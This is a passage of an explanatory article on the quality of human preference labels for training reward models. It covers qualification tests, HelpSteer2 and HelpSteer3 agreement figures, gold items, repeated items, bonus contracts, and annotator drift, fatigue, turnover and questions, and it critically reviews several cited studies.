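Chance affects who passes a qualification test. In the maths project by Lightman and colleagues, annotators had to match the researchers on at least 75% of 30 questions. Someone with a long-run match rate of 80% would fail such a test about 24% of the time, and someone with a rate of only 70% would pass about 28% of the time. Because some people pass by luck, the average score of those who pass overstates how accurate they will be in live work.

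### What raised agreement in HelpSteer2

For HelpSteer2 in 2024, NVIDIA had at least three people rate each response, instead of one as previously, and added two more if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. The project needed about 1,000 annotators. They judged two responses to each prompt, one after the other, because early analysis suggested that this improved the calibration of scores and reduced careless work.

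*HelpSteer2* reports agreement at three stages, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa. The last column gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness in the finished dataset.

| Attribute | First labels | After improvements | After final filter | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.50 |
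| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.06 |

NVIDIA and Scale AI made several changes between the first and second stages. They clarified edge cases, such as how to judge helpfulness when a prompt's instructions are unclear and whether to consider earlier turns of the conversation when judging coherence. When a response had more than three annotations, they kept the three that agreed most closely. Scale AI also reviewed the annotations and removed those from annotators it considered "untrusted" or who consistently disagreed with others.

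In the final filter, NVIDIA dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose helpfulness ratings still differed by more than two points. Over the whole project, the two companies discarded about half of all annotations.

The final filter involved no relabelling, so all of the gain in kappa for helpfulness, from 0.706 to 0.791, came from selection. The other attributes fit this explanation, because NVIDIA filtered on helpfulness alone. Kappa rose almost as much for correctness, which closely tracks helpfulness, but only by about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity, which are largely unrelated to it.

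The larger gain, from 0.465 to 0.706, is harder to attribute to particular causes. The two clarifications that NVIDIA names concern helpfulness and coherence, but agreement on correctness rose as much as agreement on helpfulness, and agreement on verbosity rose almost as much, so those two clarifications alone don't seem to explain the gain. Selecting similar helpfulness ratings doesn't seem to explain it either, because that should have had little effect on agreement about verbosity. Removing careless annotators would raise agreement on every attribute, and general practice or clarifications that NVIDIA doesn't list might do the same.

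We can roughly estimate how much each kind of selection removed. Each sample had 3.41 annotators on average. If this figure includes every annotation collected, keeping three per sample discards 12% of them, and the final filter brings the total discarded to about 21%. For the total to reach half, reviewers and the removal of untrusted annotators would have to account for the other 29 percentage points.

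### How selection raises kappa by itself

Suppose five annotators label each preference pair, each is independently right 80% of the time, and the developer keeps the three labels that agree best. With only two possible labels, at least three of the five always match, so the three it keeps are always identical.

| | All five labels | The three that agree best |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators agree | 68% | 100% |
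| Kappa | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Majority label is wrong | 5.8% | 5.8% |

Kappa is now perfect, although nobody has labelled better and the final labels haven't changed. If the five annotators had tossed coins, kappa would also have risen from 0 to 1, and about half the final labels would be wrong.

The extra labels reduce errors even if the developer discards nothing. The majority would be wrong on 10.4% of pairs with three annotators and on 5.8% with five.

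HelpSteer2's five-point scale reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If three annotators gave every response a random score from 0 to 4, quadratic-weighted kappa would be 0. If the developer then kept only the responses whose three scores lay within two points of each other, kappa would rise to 0.50. This filter would discard 48% of the random data, compared with about 10% of HelpSteer2, so the example can't be used to estimate the filter's effect on NVIDIA's kappa.

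Removing annotators who often disagree with others has a similar effect. It improves the labels if those annotators were careless. But if most annotators shared Ben's reading of ambiguous prompts and the developer wanted Ana's, the developer would end up removing Ana, which would raise agreement but make the labels worse.

To find out whether training helped, a developer should have annotators label one random batch before training and another after it, and measure agreement before discarding anything. HelpSteer2's initial agreement of 0.465 was calculated before anything was discarded, but its final figure of 0.706 was calculated afterwards. Even with nothing discarded, the comparison couldn't separate the effect of training from that of practice unless some annotators worked without training over the same period.

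NVIDIA set the limit on disagreement at two points partly because annotators may differ in taste without anyone having misunderstood the task. Agreement figures can't show whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

### Specialists in HelpSteer3

The annotators for HelpSteer2 were fluent in English and had no expertise in programming, so NVIDIA removed all prompts in other languages and used simple filters to remove those containing code. This filtering prevents label noise that a short course can't fix, since someone who can't read a program has to judge it by its appearance.

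For HelpSteer3-Preference in 2025, the company instead recruited specialists to label the prompts on science and mathematics (12.2% of the dataset), code (21.9%) and languages other than English (19.9%). With their help, the dataset covers 14 programming languages and 13 natural languages. It has 40,476 samples, more than four times as many as HelpSteer2-Preference.

Wang and colleagues credit the high agreement in HelpSteer3-Preference (a kappa of 0.890) partly to strict recruitment and the removal of annotators who did poorly. Both may have helped, but the team also filtered the labels, so we can't tell from the kappa how much. We also can't compare it directly with the 0.791 for HelpSteer2, because annotators now compared two responses instead of rating each one.

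### Trained and outside annotators

Few studies give the same pairs of responses to both trained and untrained people. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) did so with 209 pairs on subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics. One group were highly educated in-house annotators who had completed several rounds of training, and the other were annotators hired from the general public. Both groups could choose either response or call the two equally good.

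The groups gave the same answer on 70% of pairs and chose opposite responses on only 4.5%, or about nine pairs. So in most disagreements, one group saw a tie where the other saw a difference. Training may have taught people to notice smaller differences or to ignore them, but the figures don't show which.

The researchers also had GPT-4 judge 85 pairs, chosen with a focus on disagreements between the groups. GPT-4 matched the trained group on 64% of these and the outside group on 44%. This would favour training if GPT-4's judgments were correct, but GPT-4 can also be wrong. If it and the trained annotators both prefer longer answers, they will agree even on pairs where the shorter answer is better. OpenAI also used human comparisons to train GPT-4, so the model may have learned preferences that trained annotators share.

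GPT-4's answers here are another reason for doubt. The trained group disagreed with GPT-4 on 36% of the pairs, and with both GPT-4 and the outside group on only 9%. On the remaining 27%, or about 23 pairs, the two human groups gave the same answer and GPT-4 gave a different one. The figures also imply that the two groups agreed on at least 62% of the 85 pairs, which is surprisingly high for a sample meant to focus on their disagreements.

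Yan and colleagues compare the 64% with the 70% from the larger test and conclude that AI annotators are less consistent with experts than human annotators are. The two figures come from differently chosen pairs, so the comparison is unreliable. The test also can't isolate the effect of training, because the groups differed in education too.

In the InstructGPT project, unscreened annotators agreed with each other slightly more often than screened ones. Neither project checked its annotators' labels against labels that the guideline writers had settled independently, so neither shows whether screening or training made people more accurate.

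### Teaching people to follow a preference model

More controlled experiments come from research on sequential tasks, where people compare short stretches of behaviour. Learning from these comparisons requires an assumption about how people choose. They might add up the rewards in each stretch, called the partial return, or judge by regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available.

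Suppose a delivery robot picks up a coin while driving away from its destination, and another drives towards the destination without collecting anything. If reaching the destination is worth much more than the coin, an annotator who adds up the rewards so far will prefer the first robot, while one who judges by regret will prefer the second. An algorithm that assumes the wrong rule will infer the wrong rewards from their choices.

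*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests three ways of bringing people's choices into line with the algorithm's assumption about how they choose. In the first experiment, participants saw the calculated regret or partial return while choosing. In the second, the researchers trained participants to choose based on either regret or partial return. In the third, they changed the question participants answered.

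All three methods increased conformity with the intended rule, but the new questions had statistically significant effects only for particular rules in particular settings. When the researchers moved trained participants to a new task, the participants failed to conform to one of the rules there. The researchers suspect that learning a rule and then applying it elsewhere was too tiring.

Showing people the calculated values strains their memory least, but it works only if the researchers already know the rewards, and developers collect preference labels because they don't know them. The failure on the new task matters more in practice, because it suggests that an annotator who qualifies on one kind of prompt may need more training before moving to another.

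The two rules matter less for chat assistants. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, most language model training treats a response as a single decision, which largely removes the differences between preference models. The experiments support the idea that people can learn to apply a stated criterion, but they don't show how well a course teaches someone to weigh accuracy against tone in a long answer.

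### How many gold items a developer needs

Training can wear off, so developers also test annotators during live work. How well a gold test separates careful annotators from careless ones depends mainly on its length. A short test may not distinguish a careful annotator who gets 95% of gold items right from a careless one who gets 80%.

| Gold items | Correct answers needed to pass | Careful annotator fails | Careless annotator passes |
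|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10% | 64% |
| 20 | 18 | 8% | 21% |
| 100 | 89 | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Most careless annotators pass a test with two gold items. A developer who uses 20 and removes everyone below the pass mark still keeps a fifth of the careless annotators and loses one careful annotator in twelve. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend from a few tens up to a hundred gold items and add that a small set makes it easier for annotators to cheat.

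Gold items also need answers that are nearly certain. If careful people split evenly on a pair, a wrong answer doesn't show how carefully someone worked. Gold items should resemble ordinary ones, because annotators who recognise a test can concentrate on it and hurry through the rest.

To find suitable pairs cheaply, Liu and colleagues select those on which an existing reward model is most confident. In most of the six preference datasets they tested, the model agreed with the recorded preference on more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. They suggest that experts then review the candidates.

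The expert check is especially important after a guideline change, because a reward model trained on labels made under version 1 of the guidelines can assign high confidence to an answer that is wrong under version 2. Without the check, the developer would penalise annotators for following the new rule.

A test whose gold items have obvious answers can detect annotators who aren't reading, but not those who misunderstand a difficult rule. To test understanding of such rules, a developer can have the guideline writers choose difficult pairs that the guidelines clearly settle.

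Liu and colleagues tested their gold items on 90 people recruited online. Each person chose the safer of two responses in nine pairs, two of which were gold items. For half the participants, the gold items looked like any other pair. The other half saw the same pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response, a common attention check in surveys. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both gold items right.

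| Kind of gold item | Accuracy on other pairs, if both gold items right | Accuracy on other pairs, if at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking pair | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Pair with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The gap between the two groups was 11 percentage points with the ordinary-looking items and seven with the instructions. This four-point difference is in the expected direction, but each participant labelled only seven other pairs. By a rough calculation, the difference has a standard error of about five points even if equal numbers passed and failed, so it could easily be due to chance. The experiment also can't show that the bonus made people more careful, because everyone was offered one.

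### Checking annotators against themselves

Most preference pairs don't have a certain answer, so developers often ask an expert to check a sample of ordinary labels instead. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, explain why this takes so many checks. They assume that an annotator judges a share η of the pairs carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. The chance that the annotator and the expert agree is then

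agreement = (1 + c × η) / 2

Here c measures how clear the pairs are. It is the average of 4(p − ½)(q − ½), where p and q are the chances that a careful annotator and the expert choose the first response. If everyone agrees on every pair, c is 1. If people split evenly on every pair, c is 0, and a careful annotator agrees with the expert only half the time, as random guessing would.

As an alternative, Liu and colleagues propose repeating some pairs to measure intra-annotator agreement. This doesn't require an expert, and careful people can pass even if their tastes are unusual. The formula is the same, except that c now depends on how reliably careful annotators give the same answer when they see a pair again.

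The table applies both methods to a case where a developer wants to distinguish an annotator who is always careful from one who is careful 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of mistaking either for the other.

| Check | Agreement if always careful | Agreement if careful 80% of the time | Checks needed per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, clear pairs (95% of people choose the same response) | 90.5% | 82.4% | About 190 |
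| Expert, close pairs (70% choose the same response) | 58.0% | 56.4% | About 10,000 |
| Repeats, if careful people repeat 90% of choices | 90.0% | 82.0% | About 200 |
| Repeats, if careful people repeat 68% of choices | 68.0% | 64.4% | About 1,900 |

Liu and colleagues estimate that for three real preference datasets, even an ideal test, designed with exact knowledge of how people's preferences were divided, would need 100 to 500 expert checks per annotator. They consider this impractical for an annotator who produces 1,000 labels a week, since a company with enough experts to do the checking could have those experts label the data. A fourth dataset needed far fewer checks because most of its pairs had a clear winner.

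The case for testing annotators with repeated pairs depends on how consistent careful annotators are. Liu and colleagues expect them to contradict themselves rarely, but the annotators in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* made the same choice only 68.0% of the time when they judged a pair again. If all of them had been careful, repeats would still be better than expert checks on close pairs, but a developer would need about 1,900 repeats per annotator, which is nearly two weeks' work at that rate.

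Careless annotators probably don't always choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer response will make the same choices when comparisons are repeated, with almost no effort, so developers still need gold items or expert review to find systematic noise.

### How annotators respond to a pass mark

A pass mark also affects how hard people work. Suppose a developer pays a bonus to anyone who gets at least 90 out of 100 gold items right. An annotator who could reach 98% accuracy with great effort has little reason to try if 95% accuracy will almost certainly earn the bonus. With 1,000 gold items and the same 90% mark, luck matters less, so she can safely aim closer to 90%.

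Both papers by Liu and colleagues analyse this as a contract between a company that can't observe effort and an annotator who weighs pay against effort. They measure how far the company's results fall short of what it would achieve if it could see exactly how carefully people work. With a bonus for reaching a pass mark, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. If pay instead rises steadily with the number of correct checks, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Going from 100 checks to 400 therefore cuts the shortfall by about 56% under the bonus and 75% under steadily rising pay.

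This doesn't settle which contract is better. Liu and colleagues note that a pass mark gives the company clearer control over how carefully annotators work. The mathematics for both contracts assumes that annotators know the terms and choose their effort to suit them, and neither paper compares the two kinds of pay in an experiment. The pass mark should be near the quality the developer wants, because annotators may treat a bare minimum as the target.

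### Whether training teaches conformity

Annotators who learn to give the developer's answers may also learn to suppress their own. Chalkidis criticises AI companies for deciding what their models should aim for without much thought about who should decide. Screening annotators for agreement with researchers extends the companies' influence to the choice of annotators. Gold items maintain the pressure to agree after screening, because annotators can lose a bonus for giving an unusual but sincere opinion.

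Ouyang and colleagues accept part of this criticism, saying that InstructGPT follows the preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers, rather than any broader notion of human values. In a preliminary experiment, however, annotators who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had. But GPT-3 was a weak baseline, so annotators could broadly prefer InstructGPT and still disagree sharply over contested subjects.

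Training annotators to conform is appropriate for prescriptive tasks, such as applying a developer's policy on medical advice, where conformity is the goal. The same training would spoil the data if the developer wanted to know which of two poems people enjoy more.

Preference labelling often mixes the two, so developers have to decide for each question what they can fairly test. For matters of taste, repeated items are fairer than gold items because they compare annotators only with themselves. Ben's choice on the PostgreSQL pair becomes a fair gold item once the guidelines tell annotators to take such prompts literally. Before that, the item would test only whether he could guess what the developer wanted.

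## How annotators change with practice, fatigue and time

An annotator who passes every test in the first week may label differently in the tenth. People who repeat a task learn it, get quicker, tire, fall into habits and gradually shift where they draw the line between labels. These changes affect labels too differently to be grouped together as "experience", and some don't show up in the usual quality figures.

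### Four kinds of change

| Process | Accuracy | Speed | Agreement between annotators | Agreement with one's own earlier labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the task | Rises | Usually rises | Rises if everyone learns the same rule | Low at first, because people correct old mistakes |
| Getting quicker | Unchanged | Rises | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Tiring, or labelling by habit | Falls | Falls with tiredness, rises with habit | Falls, unless people share the habit | Falls with carelessness, stays high with a consistent habit |
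| Shifting standard | Rises or falls | Unchanged | Falls if one person shifts, unchanged if all shift together | Falls as the gap between the two labels grows |

No single column in the annotation data is enough to tell whether an annotator's labeling changed because of practice or fatigue. An annotator who contradicts her earlier labels may have learned something, or she may be tired. Speed is a poor guide because people work faster both when they have mastered a task and when they have stopped thinking about it.

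### What annotators learn from the work itself

In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people look for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues aimed at adolescents. Ten were experts (psychologists and communication specialists), and the other 15 were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each person labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 174 others over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch. Five people, one from each group, labelled each dialogue.

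| | First round | Repeat round |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per dialogue | 6.56 minutes | 5.86 minutes |
| Agreement between annotators (alpha), everyone | 0.319 | 0.327 |
| Experts only | 0.383 | 0.405 |
| Non-experts only | 0.290 | 0.286 |
| Average certainty, from 1 to 5 | 3.67 | 3.92 |

Annotators worked about 11% faster in the repeat round. Remembering the dialogues may have helped, but annotators also got faster during the middle weeks, when every dialogue was new. Overall agreement changed little, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The small rise in agreement among experts is based on only two annotators per dialogue.

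The agreement figure stayed flat even though many individual labels changed. On average, annotators kept only 65% of their original labels for a technique, although the total number of labels hardly changed (from 1,821 to 1,816). Use of the technique "Liking" fell by a quarter, while use of "Labeling" rose by almost half. Annotators' agreement with their own first-round labels averaged an alpha of 0.442 (0.514 for experts and 0.394 for non-experts).

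Markiewicz and colleagues think that annotators were replacing broad, intuitive labels with more specific ones, which would be learning. The annotators' standards could also have shifted, making the labels different but no better. The dialogues had no gold labels, so the study can't measure accuracy. It also had no comparison group that repeated the 30 dialogues without doing the work in between. The researchers held a calibration session after the first round. They discussed no example texts, but answering questions about the definitions could have changed how annotators applied them.

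The annotators' ratings of their own competence rose by 0.57 standard deviations and their self-confidence by 0.39. Yet they reported a heavier workload in the repeat round and rated their own performance lower. Markiewicz and colleagues suggest that people who learn more notice more of their mistakes, but tiredness after four weeks would produce similar answers. If the annotators were learning and tiring at once, the two effects could have partly cancelled out in the agreement figures.

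The researchers also gave a language model 30 labelled dialogues as examples and compared its labels for the middle dialogues with the annotators' own. The model scored 0.536 out of 1 with examples from the repeat round and 0.521 with examples from the first round. But the annotators had labelled the middle dialogues after the calibration session, so the repeat-round examples would match those labels better even if the annotators had merely settled on a common standard.

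### Long-term workers who stayed accurate

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2017) followed thousands of workers for three to nine months on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked other people's answers. The researchers focused on those who completed at least 100 tasks, which took five to seven hours.

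| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Individual workers' accuracy changed by only about three percentage points in either direction. Those who checked answers became faster with experience but not more accurate. Their time per item fell by about 25%, from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4.

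"Accuracy" here means agreement with a majority of other workers, so it wouldn't reveal a shift that all workers shared. Such a shift probably didn't happen, because new workers who checked 15,000 of the items six months later reached the same majority decision 99.3% of the time.

Accuracy can also stay high while effort falls. About 7% of the workers who described images came to rely on stock phrases that were true of almost any picture, and these descriptions were counted as correct. An annotator of preference pairs could likewise stay accurate with little effort by always choosing the longer answer, if the longer answer is usually better.

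Self-selection explains part of the stability. In an experiment, Hata and colleagues rejected work from people who scored below either 96% or 70% on recent test items. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% with either threshold, whether or not workers could see their scores, so people didn't adjust their effort to the threshold. But of the 267 workers who could see both their scores and the 96% threshold, 200 stopped once they fell below it. The workers who remained would have looked like a consistently accurate team, although nobody had improved.

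### A small team whose agreement fell

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in a smaller team. Three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language that all three spoke natively. After training on 65 tweets, they worked through seven batches of 500. Kappa (in a version that treats the five labels as equally likely by chance) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Pairs of students gave the same label about 94% of the time in the first batch and 68% in the last.

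Abdulmumin and colleagues looked for signs that the students had begun to label automatically, such as longer runs of the same label. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels during training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, most clearly for two of the three students.

But run length also depends on the mix of labels. If tweets appear in random order with the finished dataset's mix (42% negative, 43% neutral and 15% positive), an annotator with no habit of repeating labels will produce runs averaging about 1.6 labels. If one label's share rose to 60% and the others fell to 30% and 10%, the average would be about 1.85. To separate habit from a changing mix, a researcher could shuffle each student's labels within a batch and check whether the real runs are longer than the shuffled ones.

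Speed didn't explain the falling agreement. The students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was steady. Agreement fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth, after their pace had levelled off. Tweet length also made little difference.

The strongest predictor was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
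|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at the same time have similar energy and a similar view of borderline cases. But most short gaps between labels came from early batches and most long ones from late batches, so the apparent effect of the gap may partly reflect other changes between March and May, including the students' coursework deadlines. Comparing short and long gaps within the same batch would help separate the effect of the gap from the effect of those changes.

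The early agreement of 0.98 is also suspiciously high for a task in which negative and neutral are hard to tell apart. Three people can label 901 tweets within a minute of each other only if they work through the list at almost the same pace. The labelling tool hid each student's labels from the others, but the students could still have talked. If they did, the early agreement was inflated, and some of the later fall reflects the students working independently.

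#### Why the results differ

The amount of work doesn't explain the difference between the two studies. At their median pace, the students each spent roughly 10 to 20 hours on the tweets, while the median long-term worker spent about 23 hours describing images.

A more likely reason is that workers on Mechanical Turk could stop whenever they were bored or tired, and those who quit early dropped out of the analysis. The students stayed to the end, through a term's deadlines. The tasks also differed, because judging whether an ironic tweet about politics is negative depends on the annotator's standard, unlike judging whether a zebra has stripes. And with only three annotators, one or two people losing interest can pull down the figure for the whole project, which wouldn't happen with hundreds.

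Preference labelling depends on judgment, as labelling the tweets did, and takes minutes per item, as the influence dialogues did. Its workforce is often large and changing, like that of the image tasks. None of these studies followed people comparing model responses over several weeks, so how much such annotators change is unknown.

### Lapses within a session

Averages over months can't show what happens within an afternoon. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) reanalyses CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 people each sorted 200 small images into ten categories, such as cat or truck. It compares each person's accuracy on the first 100 images with their accuracy on the second 100.

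Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for 18 people (0.7%). If everyone's accuracy had stayed at the overall average of 94.9%, chance would have produced only about one such fall. Less accurate people vary more, so chance may explain a few more. The images did not cause the falls, because other people labelled the same ones correctly.

The declines took different forms. One person was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another's accuracy fell to about 15% for some 20 images, then recovered completely. A third person's accuracy declined gradually and partly recovered.

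Nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks, which required at least 8 correct answers out of 10. This is unsurprising because someone who gets all five checks right in the first half, and then has only a 70% chance of getting each of the remaining five, will still pass about 84% of the time.

These lapses did little harm to CIFAR-10H as a whole, but sorting 200 simple images is a short, easy job. Mou and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Alshabibi and colleagues of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists correctly identified 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. Comparing two long technical answers probably tires people more than sorting simple images, but it is too different from reading mammograms for us to estimate the effect from these figures.

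### Asking for the same preference twice

People don't always repeat their choices, even without fatigue or drift. In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* described earlier, ten people judged 75 pairs again without seeing their original answers.

| Original preference | Same response preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
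| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

The difference between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction, but it is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Slight preferences still contain some information. People could also answer "about the same", and did so in 18% of the study's usable judgments, so someone answering at random in those proportions would choose the same side again only about 41% of the time.

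Three days is a short time for an annotator's standards to shift, so most of the inconsistency was probably random variation in each person's choices. If each choice has a one-in-five chance of departing from the annotator's usual preference, repeated choices match 68% of the time, ignoring ties. Two annotators with identical preferences and this much random variation would also agree only 68% of the time. Some of the disagreement between annotators may therefore come from each person's own inconsistency, which calibrating annotators against each other would not remove.

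The researchers responded by testing their reward models only on pairs with a strong preference. This makes the test less noisy, but it doesn't measure how well the models judge close choices.

### How to detect drift

Hidden repeats are the most direct check on whether an annotator's labels change over time. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two researchers marked 1,000 uses of "rather than" in academic papers as annoying or legitimate. In each of two batches, each annotator saw 40 early items again later, under new identifiers and mixed in with new items. The team left the repeats out when calculating how often each label occurred, so that no item counted twice.

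A developer should check the direction of label changes as well as their number. If an annotator's standard hasn't moved, changes from "legitimate" to "annoying" should be about as common as changes the other way, even when one label is rare. If she relabels 40 items and changes eight, all in the same direction, her standard has probably shifted, because chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. Chance would produce a split at least as uneven as six to two 29% of the time.

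For preference pairs, the developer has to count changes toward or away from a trait the annotator might come to favour, such as length or a confident tone. The labelling tool shuffles the responses, so the direction "A to B" has no meaning.

The timing of repeats also matters. If an annotator matches her own labels 85% of the time within a day but 70% after a month, she has probably changed in some way over that month. The monthly figure alone could reflect either change or inconsistency.

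Repeated items show that an annotator has changed but not whether they have improved, so developers also need gold items spread evenly over the whole period. Hata and colleagues wrote 11,290 different test items for their experiment so that workers couldn't memorise them. They also found that a worker's average on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy at the end of the job with an average error of 3.4 points. They suggest relying less on test items once a worker has proved reliable. The CIFAR-10H results are a reason not to stop testing completely, because a developer who had trusted the first 100 images would have missed the person who failed after 120.

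Random item order keeps changes in the items from being mistaken for changes in the annotator. If all the coding prompts arrive in the last week, agreement may fall only because code is hard to judge. The mix of items can also change the standard annotators apply. A 2018 study by Levari and colleagues examined how a category's share of a sample affects how readily people apply it. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite that study as their reason for keeping some older papers in their second batch. The same problem arises when a model improves during labelling, because annotators who rarely see a bad response may start to mark mediocre ones down. Mixing in some responses from the older model would help.

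Even these precautions don't prevent drift. One of Zamaraeva's annotators reported that reading so many examples had made her better at noticing some uses. The team therefore checked which of their findings held in each annotator's first batch alone.

### Telling one annotator's shift from a new guideline version

Suppose five annotators, including Ben, compare pairs of responses. At the start of week 5, the developer releases version 2 of the guidelines, which adds a rule to choose the shorter of two equally informative responses. In weeks 1, 4 and 5, the developer has each annotator label the same 200 pairs, hidden among new ones. The new rule affects 100 of these pairs. The table gives the share of each set of 100 on which annotators choose the longer response.

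| | Week 1 (version 1) | Week 4 (version 1) | Week 5 (version 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected pairs, other four annotators | 60% | 60% | 15% |
| Affected pairs, Ben | 60% | 75% | 30% |
| Unaffected pairs, other four annotators | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Unaffected pairs, Ben | 55% | 70% | 70% |

The other four annotators change only in week 5 and only on affected pairs, as expected from a new rule. Ben moves 15 points towards longer responses on both kinds of pair before the new guidelines are released, so they did not cause his shift. That shift persists on the unaffected pairs in week 5, when the new rule lowers his figure on the affected pairs by 45 points, as it does for everyone else.

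A simpler check would have missed most of this. Over all 200 pairs, Ben chose the longer response 57.5% of the time in week 1 and 50% in week 5. That change looks minor because his own shift and the effect of the new rule partly offset each other. If the developer had compared only week 5 labels on affected pairs, Ben would have seemed slow to adopt version 2, but retraining him on the new rule wouldn't have fixed the problem.

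The test needs enough pairs to distinguish a real shift from chance. If Ben changes about 70 of his 200 labels between weeks 1 and 4, the 15-point shift has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. With only 20 pairs, a shift of that size would be easy to miss. The two rounds of repeats come to 400 labels, or 8% of five weeks' work for someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week.

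The developer still doesn't know whether Ben is wrong. He may have become lazy about padding, or he may have learned that the longer technical answers contain steps that users need. Comparing his accuracy on gold items from weeks 1 and 4 would help to decide. If it fell, he should review the guidelines. If it rose, the other annotators may be able to learn from him.

### When annotators leave

The labels in a dataset can drift even if no individual annotator changes. Suppose the annotators agree in a chat room to take role-play prompts literally, as the developer wants, but nobody adds this to the guidelines. Those who took part mislabel 10% of the response pairs for these prompts. Each month, a random 30% of the team leaves, and their replacements, who never saw the conversation, choose at random on these pairs.

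After three months, only 34% of the team knows the rule, and about 36% of the labels on role-play pairs are wrong. If these pairs make up a tenth of the dataset and the error rate elsewhere is 10%, noise across all new labels rises only from 10% to 12.6%. The cause is that annotators who knew the rule have left. Hidden repeats won't reveal this, because they compare each annotator only with themselves, but including a few role-play pairs among the gold items would.

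None of these studies measured how much annotator turnover adds to label noise, although one of Saeeda and colleagues' interviewees said that people easily forget details that nobody writes down. In the image tasks, the most active 20% of workers did about 90% of the work, so losing one of them would matter much more than losing a typical worker.

Turnover can also improve labels. In the experiment by Hata and colleagues, the strict, visible threshold led people who were falling short to leave, and little unwritten knowledge was lost because the task was simple image checks. Preference labelling has many more edge cases, so a developer should find out what experienced annotators know before they leave. It could have newcomers label some pairs that experienced annotators have already labelled. Where most newcomers disagree with the earlier labels in the same direction, the guidelines are probably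 missing a rule.

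## Questions, feedback, pay and working conditions

Long after their training ends, annotators still meet cases that the guidelines don't settle. Some ask for help and others guess. Their choice depends partly on whether anyone answers questions, and partly on how much they lose by giving a slow or unusual label.

### One question, two routes

Suppose Ana is comparing two answers to a question written in Spanish. One is in Spanish but has a small factual error, and the other is correct but in English. The guidelines have a rule on accuracy but none on language, so she asks which answer to prefer.

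If the project tracks questions, Ana enters hers in a form that records the pair number and the guideline version. She sets the pair aside without losing pay and moves on to the next. The guideline owner decides that the user's language matters more than a small error, and adds that rule with Ana's pair as an example. Every annotator receives the new version, and a colleague checks whether earlier labels contradict it.

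If the project has only a chat channel, Ana posts her question there and a team lead replies an hour later. In a team of 50, perhaps 12 people see the reply before newer messages push it out of view, and the other 38 keep deciding for themselves.

On later pairs in the table that raise the same problem, annotators who don't know the answer split evenly between the two responses, and those who know it follow it 90% of the time.

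| | Wrong labels on these pairs | Agreement between two annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers | 50% | 50% |
| Correct answer in the chat | 40% | 52% |
| Mistaken answer in the chat | 60% | 52% |
| Correct answer in the guidelines | 10% | 82% |

Annotators agree equally often whether the chat answer is right or wrong, so measuring agreement wouldn't reveal that a colleague had given bad advice. A mistake in the guidelines would do more damage because everyone would follow it. It would make 90% of these labels wrong, and annotators would still agree 82% of the time. But the rule would be in writing, so someone could challenge it and then find the affected labels.

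Tracking works only if answers come quickly. Annotators who can't set a pair aside will guess if the owner takes three days to reply. A simpler arrangement is for one person to read the channel each evening and move any answer about labelling into the guidelines. A shared chat room may have been enough for InstructGPT's small team, but it doesn't suit a project with thousands of annotators.

An article on the Turkish news site bianet describes the experience of Victoria (a pseudonym), a communications expert who worked through a labour broker on a project for a leading AI laboratory. She said that team leads rarely responded to questions about faulty tasks or shifting guidelines, and that some had written "No DMs!" or "Don't tag me!" on their profiles.

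### What US data workers report

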